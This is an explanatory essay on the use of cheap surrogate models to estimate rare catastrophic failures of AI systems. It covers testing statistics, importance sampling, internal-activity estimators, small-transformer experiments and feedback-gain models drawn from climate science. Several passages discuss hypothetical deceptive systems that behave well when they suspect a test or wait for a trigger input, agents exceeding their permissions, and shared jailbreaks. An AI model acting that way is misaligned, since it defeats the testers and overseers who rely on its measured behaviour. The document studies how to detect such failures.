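# The validity of cheap surrogate models for forecasting tail risks from advanced AI

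## What a surrogate model is and what it stands in for

A surrogate model is a fast model used in place of a target that is too slow, expensive or dangerous to run in full, or impossible to run in full. For example, engineers estimating the chance that a reactor part will rupture may need a million runs of a detailed simulation that takes hours per run. Instead, they run the simulation a few hundred times, fit a simple formula to the results and evaluate the formula a million times. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, reviews this practice for complex industrial systems, whose certified simulations usually take too much computation to estimate the probability of a critical failure directly.

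AI researchers have taken up surrogate models because the harms that worry them most are rare, and some have never happened. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI still calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risk by "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define those methods. The fields that already use surrogates also have no common standard for sampling the target, choosing the type of model or measuring its error, according to *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI* (Semenova, 2025).

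Tail risk is the risk from outcomes that are very unlikely and very harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, gives the example of a powerful engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. Almost every suggestion is useful, but for a tiny share of descriptions the assistant would propose something that causes large-scale harm. Its failure probability is the chance that a description drawn from a stated distribution leads to such a proposal. The distribution must be stated because the same assistant can have a much higher failure probability on projects written by an attacker than on ordinary ones.

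Some harms are also irreversible, meaning that the system enters a state it cannot leave. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, cannot recall the copies. Forecasters can correct a poor forecast of a reversible harm after seeing the damage, but when the harm is irreversible, that observation comes too late to be of use.

Feedback occurs when a quantity affects its own later growth. Reinforcing feedback amplifies change, as when better AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI systems. Balancing feedback dampens change, as when visible harm from AI leads to regulation that slows development. Reinforcing feedback can weaken balancing feedback. For example, Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, summarises a report on automated AI research that predicts human oversight of the research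 will decline as AI does more of it, and that faster progress will make it harder for people to notice what is happening and intervene.

Overshoot happens when the balancing response comes too late to stop growth from passing a level that people can sustain or control. Staff of AI companies described this danger in a 2026 statement printed in Import AI. They warned that AI capability could accelerate past anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately set the pace of frontier AI development.

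A system dynamics model is a set of equations for stocks (amounts), flows (rates of change), feedbacks and delays. A stock might be the capability of the best AI systems, and the flow into it the yearly improvement. In the simplest version, capability grows by a fixed percentage each year. Calibration means setting the model's parameters so that its output matches known data, which here means choosing the percentage that best reproduces past benchmark scores. But if AI systems gradually take over AI research, so that the percentage rises with capability, a model with a fixed percentage may fit the past very well and still go wrong, whatever percentage is chosen. This is structural error, which comes from the form of the equations. The National Academies in the United States use the term "model discrepancy" for the gap between model and reality that remains even at the best input settings.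 In this example, the gap is caused by an omitted feedback, which is a feedback that operates in the target but that the surrogate leaves out or holds constant.

### Why direct testing runs out

The simplest way to learn how often an AI system fails is to run it and count the failures, but when failures are rare, the count is zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an evaluation set typically holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

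*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical chat model that refuses almost every forbidden request, but will probably answer one if the prompt is of a rare kind that occurs once in every hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts has about a 99 per cent chance of containing no prompts of this kind. A deployment of ten billion prompts will contain about a hundred. A tester would need to run some 300 million prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

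If all of the million tests come back clean, the tester can put an upper limit on the probability of the event being tested for. After n cases without the event, for n above 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credited the rule to Hanley and reminded surgeons that it applies when an operation has gone well every time so far.

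If each test fails independently with probability p, the probability that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is 5 per cent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact solution for small clinical trials, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

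A million tests without a failure therefore bound the failure rate at about 3 in a million with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, ten billion uses would still produce 30,000 failures. The true rate could be far below this bound, since the model in Schwarzer and Niekum's example, with its hundred failures, would usually pass the same test. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in ten billion uses would take thirty billion tests without a failure, three times the number of uses in the deployment.

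Even these numbers make the test look more reliable than it is, because they assume that deployment resembles it. Multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures, but *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) presents this only as a first-order approximation for independent uses under fixed conditions. Neither condition holds when users share a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly notes that a shift in inputs, whether caused by an attacker or accidental, can make a failure that was negligible in training significantly more common.

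An average can also hide a group that was barely tested. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to subgroups of patients, such as one sex or age band. The same arithmetic applies to prompts. If only 1,000 of the million test prompts were in Swahili, the absence of failures can only bound the failure rate on Swahili prompts at 3 in 1,000.

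Testers can search for failures instead of waiting for them. Red teams do this by attacking a system to find its faults. A more formal method is importance sampling, in which the tester draws failure-prone inputs more often than they naturally occur, then reweights the results to estimate the true probability of failure. Both methods help, but the Alignment Research Center observes that a red team may never find a catastrophic input if such inputs are rare enough, and that a system that only pretends to be benign may behave well whenever it suspects a test. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately provoking many severe failures may itself be dangerous. The remaining option is to use a surrogate, which lets testers infer rare failures from something easier or safer to observe.

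### Three kinds of surrogate

When the target can be run only a limited number of times, a modeller can run it on a sample of inputs and fit a surrogate that predicts the output from the input. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) calls such a statistical stand-in an emulator. The modeller then uses the surrogate to sort a very large number of new inputs into failures and non-failures, and the share of failures is the estimated failure probability. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) presents a method intended to do this with hundreds of target runs. An AI developer could do the same with an agent that needs hours of computing for every task. The developer would run the agent on a few hundred tasks, fit a small model that predicts from the task description whether the agent will exceed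 its permissions, and apply that model to a million descriptions.

Such an estimate depends heavily on which runs of the target the modeller uses to fit the surrogate. According to *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026), initial samples that are too few or badly spread can prevent the surrogate from capturing the target's true behaviour and bias the failure probability. The standard procedure also assumes that the target need not be run again after the fitting, so a region of failures that the first few hundred runs missed can remain undetected.

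The National Research Council pairs the emulator with the reduced-order model, which simplifies the target's own workings. The Alignment Research Center has tried something close to this on neural networks. Its researchers describe the activity in each layer by a simple probability distribution, such as a Gaussian, and work out how that distribution changes from layer to layer. They then use the final distribution to estimate the probability of catastrophe, without having to find an input that causes a failure. In the Center's experiments so far, this approach has not beaten baselines that use importance sampling.

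Statistical extrapolation requires only a pattern that can be extended beyond the range of the data. The forecaster doesn't need to explain how inputs lead to outputs. Jones and colleagues use risk scores, which measure on a continuous scale how close a model comes to failure on one input. They extend a line through the highest scores in a small test to predict the highest score in a large deployment. Forecasters of AI progress also extrapolate when they project benchmark trends into future years, using calendar time in place of the number of queries. Both kinds of forecast depend on the assumption that the pattern will continue, which the data alone cannot establish.

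A small feedback model of society or of AI development starts from a theory of what drives what. The modeller specifies the stocks and the causal links between them, picks parameters, and runs the equations forward. *systems dynamics model for pausing ai*, a project of the 2026 AI Safety Camp, links the growth of AI capability to public harm, and public harm to regulatory constraint. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has published a model of a race between cooperative and uncooperative AI labour, in which human labour starts large and shrinks in importance. Models like these run in moments and can generate a course of events that no data set yet contains, including overshoot, but only through the feedback loops that the modeller included.

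Many models of AI risk contain no feedback loops. According to Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, most current models are snapshots that pair a likely line of attack with an assumed defence, though in practice defenders adapt and attackers change tactics in response. Part of the reason is that the Bayesian network, a popular tool that links variables with arrows carrying conditional probabilities, does not allow loops in its standard form. The workshop's participants knew that the remedy is to model the feedback between attack and defence, but each such link adds parameters that someone must estimate from very little data.

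### Targets that can be run and targets that cannot

How far anyone can trust these surrogates depends above all on whether the system they stand in for can be run. A developer can run an AI system again to check a forecast. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from as few as 100 queries and compared them with what happened on as many as 90,000. When such a forecast is wrong, the modeller can measure the error and run the system more in the region where the surrogate did badly.

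The check is only partial. The budget limits the number of runs, and by the rule of three, if none of n runs produces a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. The check also covers only the inputs that testers thought to draw, which may differ from those that users send. For the worst outcomes it has to rely on a proxy, because nobody should cause a real catastrophe to score a forecast. For example, a developer can test whether a model writes out dangerous instructions, but that test can't show whether someone would then use them.

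AI development will happen only once, so nobody can rerun the next ten years with slower regulators, or sample a thousand versions and count those in which oversight collapsed. In mature fields, records of past events partly make up for this. Insurers, for example, check models of flood risk against flood records. Jackson and colleagues find no equivalent for catastrophic AI risk, because the events have not occurred and near misses are poorly documented. They also note that a risk model cannot be shown to be valid until its predictions are compared with outcomes, and waiting for those outcomes would defeat the model's purpose.

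Engineers who cannot test a system to destruction can instead compare the simplified formula with the certified simulation it stands in for. Forecasters of AI development have no such simulation, so if oversight keeps pace with capability in one small model and falls behind in another, they cannot settle the disagreement by checking both against a larger, trusted model.

The same kind of surrogate can stand in for different kinds of target. For example, the same short program may fit a straight line to risk scores or to yearly benchmark results. A developer can test the first fit this week by running more queries, but has to wait for the predicted years to test the second. A model of the future can still be partly checked before then. A modeller can run a backtest, which compares the model's output with past data not used to fit it, and can test single components, such as how much AI tools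 speed up a programmer's work. But the past data available for a backtest cover a short period and include none of the catastrophes being forecast. Even if every component agrees with the evidence, the model may lack a feedback that connects them, and testing the components one at a time will not reveal that error.

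## Why a surrogate can be accurate on average and wrong about rare failures

A developer who fits a surrogate to a few hundred runs of an AI system will probably test it on more runs and look at the average error. A low average error is good evidence that the surrogate is accurate in ordinary cases, but weak evidence that it is accurate about rare failures.

Let x be a case, such as a prompt or a task, drawn from a stated distribution. Let g(x) be the real system's score on that case, with higher scores meaning more dangerous behaviour, and let t be the threshold above which the behaviour counts as a failure. The failure probability is then

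p = P(g(x) > t)

The modeller replaces g(x) with a cheap score s(x) and computes P(s(x) > t). All that matters for this calculation is which side of t each case falls on. With t = 4, a surrogate that gives a case a score of 3 when the true score is 1 has made a large error, but the case counts as safe either way. The estimate goes wrong only through missed failures, where g(x) is above t and s(x) is not, and false alarms, where s(x) is above t and g(x) is not:

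P(s(x) > t) − p = P(false alarm) − P(missed failure)

A surrogate can be poor on average and still give the right failure probability. Suppose the true scores follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A surrogate that returned 0 for every safe case and 5 for every failure would have a root-mean-square error of about 1, no better than guessing the average score every time, yet its failure probability would be exact. A surrogate can also be accurate on average and give the wrong failure probability, which is more dangerous because the usual check, average error, doesn't reveal it.

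### Two numerical examples

With standard normal scores and a failure threshold of t = 4, the true failure probability is 32 in a million. A surrogate that scores every case half a standard deviation too low registers a failure only when the true score exceeds 4.5, which happens 3.4 times in a million, so its estimate is too low by a factor of about nine. The same error matters more for rarer failures, because each further step into the tail of a normal distribution reduces the probability by a larger factor. The surrogate understates the failure probability by a factor of 2.4 at a threshold of 1 and about 25 at a threshold of 6.

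A constant error is easy to find and correct. If a surrogate always scores 0.5 too low, the modeller can detect this from a few ordinary runs and add 0.5 to each score.

Suppose instead the surrogate is perfect except in one small region, which contains 10 of every 100,000 cases. In that region the true scores are 8 higher than the surrogate's. For a chat model, the region might be prompts in an unusual file format that its safety training never covered. Nearly every case in the region is a failure, so the region adds about 10 in 100,000 to the failure probability and brings the true figure to about 13 in 100,000. The surrogate still gives 3.2 in 100,000, about a quarter of the true figure.

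The root-mean-square error of this surrogate is √(0.0001 × 8²), or 0.08, which is less than a sixth of the error of the surrogate with the constant offset. With an error this small, the surrogate accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variance in the true scores. A tester would usually measure an even smaller error, because a check on 1,000 fresh runs has a 90 per cent chance of containing no case from the region, and the measured error would then be zero.

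Surrogates are usually fitted by minimising average error. A region of 1 case in 10,000 contributes almost nothing to that average, so the surrogate is more likely to be wrong there. The Alignment Research Center met the same difficulty in its plan to model the activity inside a neural network. In one version of the plan, the model learns a set of features that describe the activity as well as possible on average. A feature for lethality might be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing typical behaviour, so the fitting may leave it out. The Center lists finding a better fitting objective among its major open questions.

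Jing Li and Dongbin Xiu showed in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* (2010) that sampling a surrogate can produce a wrong failure probability no matter how accurate the surrogate is. Accuracy here means a small error averaged over all cases, which still leaves room for some cases to be misclassified. When failures are rare enough, the misclassified cases can outnumber the failures that the surrogate gets right.

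Drawing more cases from the surrogate doesn't reveal the failures it misses. Evaluating it a billion times instead of a million reduces the random error of the estimate, but the estimate still converges on the wrong number. Only further runs of the real system can correct it, so the modeller has to choose which cases to run there.

### Spending real runs where they count

Li and Xiu proposed running the real system on cases whose surrogate score falls in a band around the threshold, and trusting the surrogate on cases far from it. This works very well for the constant error of 0.5, because every missed failure has a surrogate score between 3.5 and 4, and a band from 3.5 to 4.5 catches them all. Only about 31 in a million cases fall in the band, so about 31 real runs give the same failure count as a million would.

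The band contains only about 1 in 5,000 of the missed failures, because the surrogate gives cases in the missed region ordinary scores, mostly between −2 and 2. The modeller could widen the band, but it would have to be very wide to guarantee that few failures are missed. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of cases on which the surrogate is wrong by more than w is at most the square of its root-mean-square error divided by w². If the root-mean-square error is 0.08, w must be about 25 to guarantee that this share is below 1 in 100,000. Practically every case falls in a band that wide, so the modeller would have to run the real system on practically all of them.

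Engineers who have to certify a system often prefer an estimate that can be too high but never too low. Bousquet reviews such conservative estimates. The simplest method is to find the surrogate's largest possible error, w, and lower the threshold to t − w, so that the count includes every failure. With the constant error of 0.5, this means counting every surrogate score above 3.5, which gives exactly the right answer. With the missed region, w is 8 and the threshold falls to −4, so the bound is valid but useless because the count includes more than 99.99 per cent of all cases.

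A conservative bound of this kind requires fewer real runs than the band, but it also requires knowing how wrong the surrogate can be at its worst, which ordinary runs don't show. In engineering, that knowledge sometimes comes from physics. For example, a beam that breaks under one load will break under every larger one, but nobody has found a comparable law for prompts.

The more general repair is importance sampling. Let f(x) be the probability of a case under the stated distribution, and let h(x) be its probability under the distribution that the tester actually draws from. The failure probability is then

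p = average, over cases drawn from h, of (1 if g(x) > t, otherwise 0) × f(x)/h(x)

The ratio f(x)/h(x) does the reweighting, so a failure on a case drawn a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth.

With standard normal scores and a threshold of 4, a tester could draw from a bell curve centred on 4 instead of 0. Half of the draws would then be failures, each with a very small weight. A thousand such draws estimate the failure probability with a standard error of about 7 per cent of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about seven million draws to do as well. This reduction depends on knowing where the failures are. A surrogate can help find them even when its own estimate of the failure probability is wrong.

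Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011), in *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis*, address this problem for engineering simulations. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives each new case a predicted score and a standard deviation that grows with distance from the simulations already run. From these two numbers they calculate π(x), the probability that the case is a failure given the runs so far. In one example, the predicted score wrongly classes a safe case as a failure, but π(x) for that case is 60 per cent, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that it is safe.

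They then average π(x) over many cases from the stated distribution. This average, which they call the augmented failure probability, takes no real runs. It isn't yet the failure probability, because it mixes the rate at which cases fail with the surrogate's own uncertainty about them. To separate the two, they draw a second set of cases in proportion to π(x)f(x), which favours cases that are both common and suspect, and run the real system on each. A case that fails scores 1/π(x) and a case that doesn't scores 0. The average of these scores is the correction factor, and

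failure probability = augmented failure probability × correction factor

This method is importance sampling, with the surrogate used to select the cases. The correction factor is 1 if the surrogate classifies every case correctly and with certainty. A factor above 1 means the surrogate underestimated the risk.

Dubourg and colleagues tested the method on a formula with 2, 50 and 100 random inputs and failure probabilities between 2 and 5 in 1,000. Ordinary sampling took between 522,000 and 1.45 million runs. The corrected surrogate took 112, 1,800 and 2,700 runs respectively, and its answers for 50 and 100 inputs were within 2 per cent of the sampling results. The largest gap, about 5 per cent, was for 2 inputs, where 100 correction runs had led to no correction. For a simulated shell roof with about a 1.3 in 10,000 chance of buckling, the method gave nearly the same answer as an established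 sampling technique and needed about half as many simulations.

In principle the method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the truth over many repetitions, provided that π(x) is above zero wherever the system can fail. But a tester makes only one estimate, which can be far off if the surrogate is confident about the missed region. Suppose it gives cases there a π(x) of one in a million. A set of 1,000 correction runs then has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of including any of them. If it includes none, the correction factor comes out near 1 and the estimate stays four times too low. If it includes a failure from the region, that failure is weighted by a million and pushes the estimate up to about 3 per cent, more than 200 times too high.

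The tester can guard against this by making some real runs on cases that the surrogate classifies as safe. By the rule of three, though, it takes about 30,000 ordinary runs to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting a failure region that contains 1 in 10,000 cases. A few real runs on suspect cases correct a boundary that the surrogate has roughly found. But only runs on unsuspected cases protect against a region it has missed altogether, and that takes nearly as many runs as direct testing.

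### Estimating failures from inside a neural network

An engineer usually has a score to work with, such as the stress in a beam, but for an AI system someone has to build the score first. The Alignment Research Center proposes a catastrophe detector, a program that checks an action the AI system suggests and flags it if it would cause large-scale harm. The obvious way to build one is with a weaker AI model that people trust. The weaker model could use more computing time than the stronger one, query it about each part of its plan, run experiments to check the answers, and flag anything it can't interpret.

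The Center admits that it doesn't know how to build a working detector. A much stronger model might find harmful actions that the weaker one has no chance of recognising. If it could also identify those actions, it could cause a catastrophe while appearing benign. Some harmless actions may also trigger false alarms, just as slightly altered images cause errors in image classifiers, and if these are common enough they will make real alarms hard to pick out. The detector is thus a surrogate for human judgement of harm, and even a perfect estimate of how often it fires would reflect its missed failures and false alarms.

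Once it had a detector, the Center would use the network's structure to estimate how often the detector fires. Suppose the detector fires only when an action is extreme in 20 separate respects, and the network has a feature for each respect that is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

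This estimate depends on the 20 features being independent. If one kind of prompt switched them all on at once, the true probability could be as high as 1 in 100. The Center gives its own example of how assuming independence can go wrong. A network calculates a complicated yes-or-no property of its input, calculates it again, and checks that the two results agree, which they always do. But a method that models the network one layer at a time doesn't keep track of how the first result was calculated, so it treats the two results as separate coin tosses and estimates that they agree half the time. For this reason among others, the Center considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed, and presents it mainly because it is easy to explain.

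It also argues that rough estimates might be good enough to distinguish a harmless system from one that is only pretending to be harmless. A harmless system would almost never cause a catastrophe by accident, because catastrophic actions are complicated. A deceptive system that occasionally mistakes a test for a real opportunity would cause one far more often, so an estimate that was wrong by a large factor could still reveal the difference. This is plausible if the estimate is wrong by a similar factor for both systems, but an error from missing a region would mostly affect the deceptive one.

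### Tests on small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024), researchers at the Center, tested these ideas on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often each model would output a particular token (a word or piece of a word) next. The models always output the token with the highest internal score, so g(x) can be the target token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens, with a threshold of zero. To find the true probabilities for comparison, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. They then selected up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs, too few to expect even one example by ordinary sampling.

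Two of the methods used importance sampling. One made each input token more or less likely according to how much it tended to raise the target output's score, treating every position separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raised the score. It could therefore find combinations of tokens that produce the target output, as when an output appears only if the last two input tokens match.

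The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal activity, without needing an input that produced the target. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the target's lead over its rivals and estimated the target's probability from the tail. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split the activity on each input into a part along one important direction and a remainder. It then paired each part with every remainder, as if the two were independent, so 65,000 real inputs yielded more than 4 billion synthetic combinations.

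Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate and larger for an underestimate than for an overestimate by the same factor. On the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 for the random walk, 1.92 for token-by-token importance sampling, 2.16 for recombination and 2.48 for the bell curve. A single estimate has a loss of 1.48 if it is about four times too low or eleven times too high. The bell curve, the closest of the four to the textbook calculation with normal scores, barely improved on the loss of 2.62 from giving the same well-chosen constant for every token.

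Recombination improved when Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, but it levelled off before it matched the importance-sampling methods. More data reduced its random error but not the error from its false assumption of independence. Wu and Hilton remained interested in recombination because importance sampling has to find at least one failure, which is sometimes infeasible. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but we can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

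Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, for which the loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer who doesn't know the true probabilities can't make that adjustment.

### What a stricter evaluation found in 2026

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026, repeats the test on the same models, distributions and probability range without the adjustment. It also corrects a bug in the public code for recombination. Its loss function stays finite when an estimate is zero, and a parameter α sets how heavily it penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, where the loss is nearly the one Wu and Hilton used, the low estimate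 gets almost five times the penalty of the high one.

The paper adds a new method, multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. The method starts from 2,000 samples of the model's internal activity and keeps the 40 per cent that come closest to producing the target token. It copies these to restore the original number, then moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the cutoff for that 40 per cent. It repeats these steps with a higher cutoff each round, and multiplies together the shares kept to get the estimate. About 23 rounds are enough to reach a probability of 1 in a billion.

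| Method | α = 1.5: 1, 2 and 4 layers | α = 2: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token importance sampling | 225; 443; 707 | 84,000; 338,000; 538,000 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 456; 453; 380 | 312,000; 285,000; 279,000 |
| Recombination | 67; 54; 47 | 8; 2,017; 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17; 51; 28 | 670; 20,500; 4,547 |

Recombination now beats both forms of importance sampling on every model, reversing the 2024 ranking. This is because importance sampling often finds no input that works for the rarest tokens and returns zero, which is visible in the individual estimates but was hidden by the earlier adjustment. Recombination never fails this way, but it overestimates, most strongly for the rarest tokens. Splitting has less bias, but its errors vary more from token to token.

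Whether splitting or recombination is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. If overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, splitting does better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly as well as recombination on the two-layer model. If underestimates are worse, recombination does better because it tends to overestimate. For an audit of catastrophic risk, the paper recommends an α between 3 and 6, which would favour a method that errs on the high side. That is a reasonable choice for a warning system but a poor one for comparing the danger with some other risk, which requires an accurate estimate.

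None of the methods is accurate in absolute terms. At α = 1.5, an average loss of 17 is equivalent to every estimate being wrong by a factor of about 110, although a few very bad estimates can account for much of that average. The reference values are also imprecise. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, which gives a standard error of 48 per cent. When the paper excludes the tokens seen least often, splitting no longer consistently beats recombination at α = 1.5, though it still does better if the loss gives extra weight to the rarest remaining tokens.

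The paper also separates the sources of error by running splitting and recombination five times on each of 264 targets. Differences between repeated runs made up at most 1.2 per cent of the variance in the error (measured on a logarithmic scale), and nearly all the rest was error that recurred in every run. Getting the same answer from repeated estimates is therefore almost no evidence that the answer is right.

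Much of the repeatable error in splitting seems to come from the assumed shape of the tail. As the method moves the copies around, it samples from a distribution fitted to the network's activity rather than from the real activity, so the fitted distribution is itself a surrogate. In a small check on random hexadecimal text, with 12 target tokens, a fitted bell curve put 92 per cent of the estimates at least a thousandfold too low. The share fell to 8 per cent with a heavier-tailed curve, the paper's default, and to zero with a still heavier one. The choice made little difference on two other input distributions. All the curves were fitted to the same kind of ordinary samples, which contain little information about which tail is right.

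Other work from 2026 gives some reason for optimism. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that Wilson Wu and colleagues modelled the activity inside wide networks with random weights and estimated some low-probability events better than sampling did. Trained networks are harder to model because training creates correlations that break an independence assumption. Angell and colleagues studied complete answers instead of single tokens. They altered a model's internal activity to make it unsafe, collected harmful answers to a fixed prompt from the altered version, and reweighted them to estimate how often the original would give such answers. This needed far fewer samples than prompting the original repeatedly.

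### What a stated input distribution leaves out

All of these estimates depend on a specified distribution of inputs. In the tests on small models, the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as English words picked by frequency or capital letters following the words "He screamed". Real prompts have grammar, context and a purpose. The failures were single tokens, which a developer could block, whereas the behaviour that worries people unfolds over many steps, as when an agent forms a plan and carries it out. Wu and Hilton acknowledge both limits and suggest that a second language model could generate realistic inputs, and that a failure could be defined by asking another model a question, such as whether a piece of code contains bugs. Each change would make the test more realistic by adding another surrogate, with one model standing in for the users and the other for the judge.

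The choice of prompt distribution can matter more than any of the errors discussed so far. In the example of the missed region, 1 case in 10,000 fell in the region and the failure probability was 1.3 in 10,000. If users discover the region and send 1 prompt in 100 there, the failure probability rises to 1 per cent, about 76 times higher, even though the system has not changed. A tester who knew the new distribution could reweight the old runs, but attackers choose their prompts after seeing what works, so the tester cannot know that distribution in advance.

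Testers can deliberately broaden the input distribution. The Alignment Research Center considers adding random noise to the training inputs, or treating the red team's method of generating attacks as a distribution and estimating the chance that an attack succeeds, even if the team never finds one that does. At the extreme, a distribution that gives every possible input some probability would include any catastrophic ones. A failure probability above zero would then show that the system can fail, but it would be a poor forecast of how often it will, because most of the inputs would look nothing like what users send.

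A deceptive system might also be waiting for one input it expects to encounter in the world, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it thinks someone will eventually publish. Testers who can't produce that input also can't assign it a realistic probability. The Center hopes to build estimates that draw on whatever the system itself knows about future inputs, but it has not yet found a way to do so.

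## How a missing feedback or delay changes the forecast

A small model of AI development that leaves out a feedback or a delay may still fit past data and predict the typical outcome almost correctly. But its estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome may be wrong by a large factor.

### How feedback multiplies a response

Suppose a new research tool raises AI capability by 1 unit, and the better AI then speeds up research enough to add another f units. Those f units lead to f² more, and so on. If f is below 1, the total settles at

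1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f)

Engineers call this total the gain. The number f is the combined strength of all the feedbacks, counting reinforcing ones as positive and balancing ones as negative. If f is 1 or more, each round adds at least as much as the one before and the total grows without limit.

The effect of leaving out a feedback depends on how strong the others are. Suppose a modeller leaves out a reinforcing feedback of strength 0.1. If the other feedbacks add up to 0.5, the model gives a gain of 2 when the true gain is 2.5. If they add up to 0.8, the model gives a gain of 5 when the true gain is 10.

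Climate scientists have debated this formula in the most detail. They use it to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Without feedbacks it would be about 1.2 degrees Celsius, but warming changes clouds, ice and water vapour in ways that cause more warming. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) gave f a normal distribution with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, values typical of climate model studies, and calculated the resulting distribution of 1.2/(1 − f).

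The bell curve for f produces a lopsided curve for warming. *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?* (Roe and Armour, 2011) gives a median warming of 3.4 degrees, with a 5 per cent chance of less than 2.1 degrees and a 5 per cent chance of more than 8.6. The upper tail is long because a small error in f changes the gain by roughly that error times the square of the gain. At a gain of 3, an error of 0.1 in f changes the gain by about 0.9.

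With these numbers, leaving out a feedback of 0.1 would lower the mean of f to 0.55. The median warming would fall by about a fifth, from 3.4 to 2.7 degrees, but the chance of more than 8 degrees of warming would fall from 6 per cent to 1 per cent.

Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of the individual feedbacks would do little to narrow forecasts of warming. Their formula supports this for warming of between 4.5 and 8 degrees, which has an 18 per cent chance whether the standard deviation of f is 0.20 or 0.10. But halving the standard deviation cuts the chance of more than 8 degrees from 16 per cent to 2 per cent. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) objected that, on Roe and Baker's own assumptions, a narrower spread in the feedbacks narrows the spread in sensitivity almost in proportion. Better measurement of feedbacks is therefore well worth the effort for forecasting the far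 tail.

### Where the gain formula breaks down

The formula assumes that f stays the same however large the response becomes. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, objected that this assumption fails exactly where the formula gives its most alarming answers. When f is close to 1, the term (1 − f) almost vanishes, so terms that are normally too small to matter decide the outcome. They kept the next term in the equation. If ΔT is the warming, their equation can be written as

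(1 − f)ΔT + bΔT² = 1.2

If b is positive, balancing feedback gets stronger as the planet warms. The warming at f = 1 is then finite, at √(1.2/b). Zaliapin and Ghil therefore attributed the extreme sensitivity to treating a curved relationship as a straight line.

In their reply, Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, accepted the algebra but argued that b is too small to matter much. In the published climate simulations they surveyed, b lay between about −0.018 and +0.018 per degree. When b is negative, reinforcing feedback gets stronger with warming. Solving the equation at these two extremes gives the following warming in degrees:

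| f | Constant feedback (b = 0) | Balancing feedback strengthens (b = +0.018) | Reinforcing feedback strengthens (b = −0.018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.65 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 0.7 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 4.3 | no limit |
| 0.9 | 12.0 | 5.8 | no limit |

At f = 0.5 the three columns nearly agree. At f = 0.9, leaving out the strengthening of balancing feedback doubles the forecast. Leaving out the strengthening of reinforcing feedback causes a larger error, because with that strengthening included, the equation has no solution above f = 0.71 and the warming keeps growing until some process outside the equation stops it.

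Roe and Armour measured how much a positive b would shorten the upper tail. They adjusted f so that every version of the model gave the same typical warming, as a modeller calibrating each version to the same data would have to do. They then divided the distance from the median to the 95th percentile by the distance from the median to the 5th, which gives 1 for a symmetric distribution. The constant-feedback model gave 4.0. The largest positive b in the studies they surveyed reduced this to 2.8, and making the distribution symmetric would take a b about 20 times larger.

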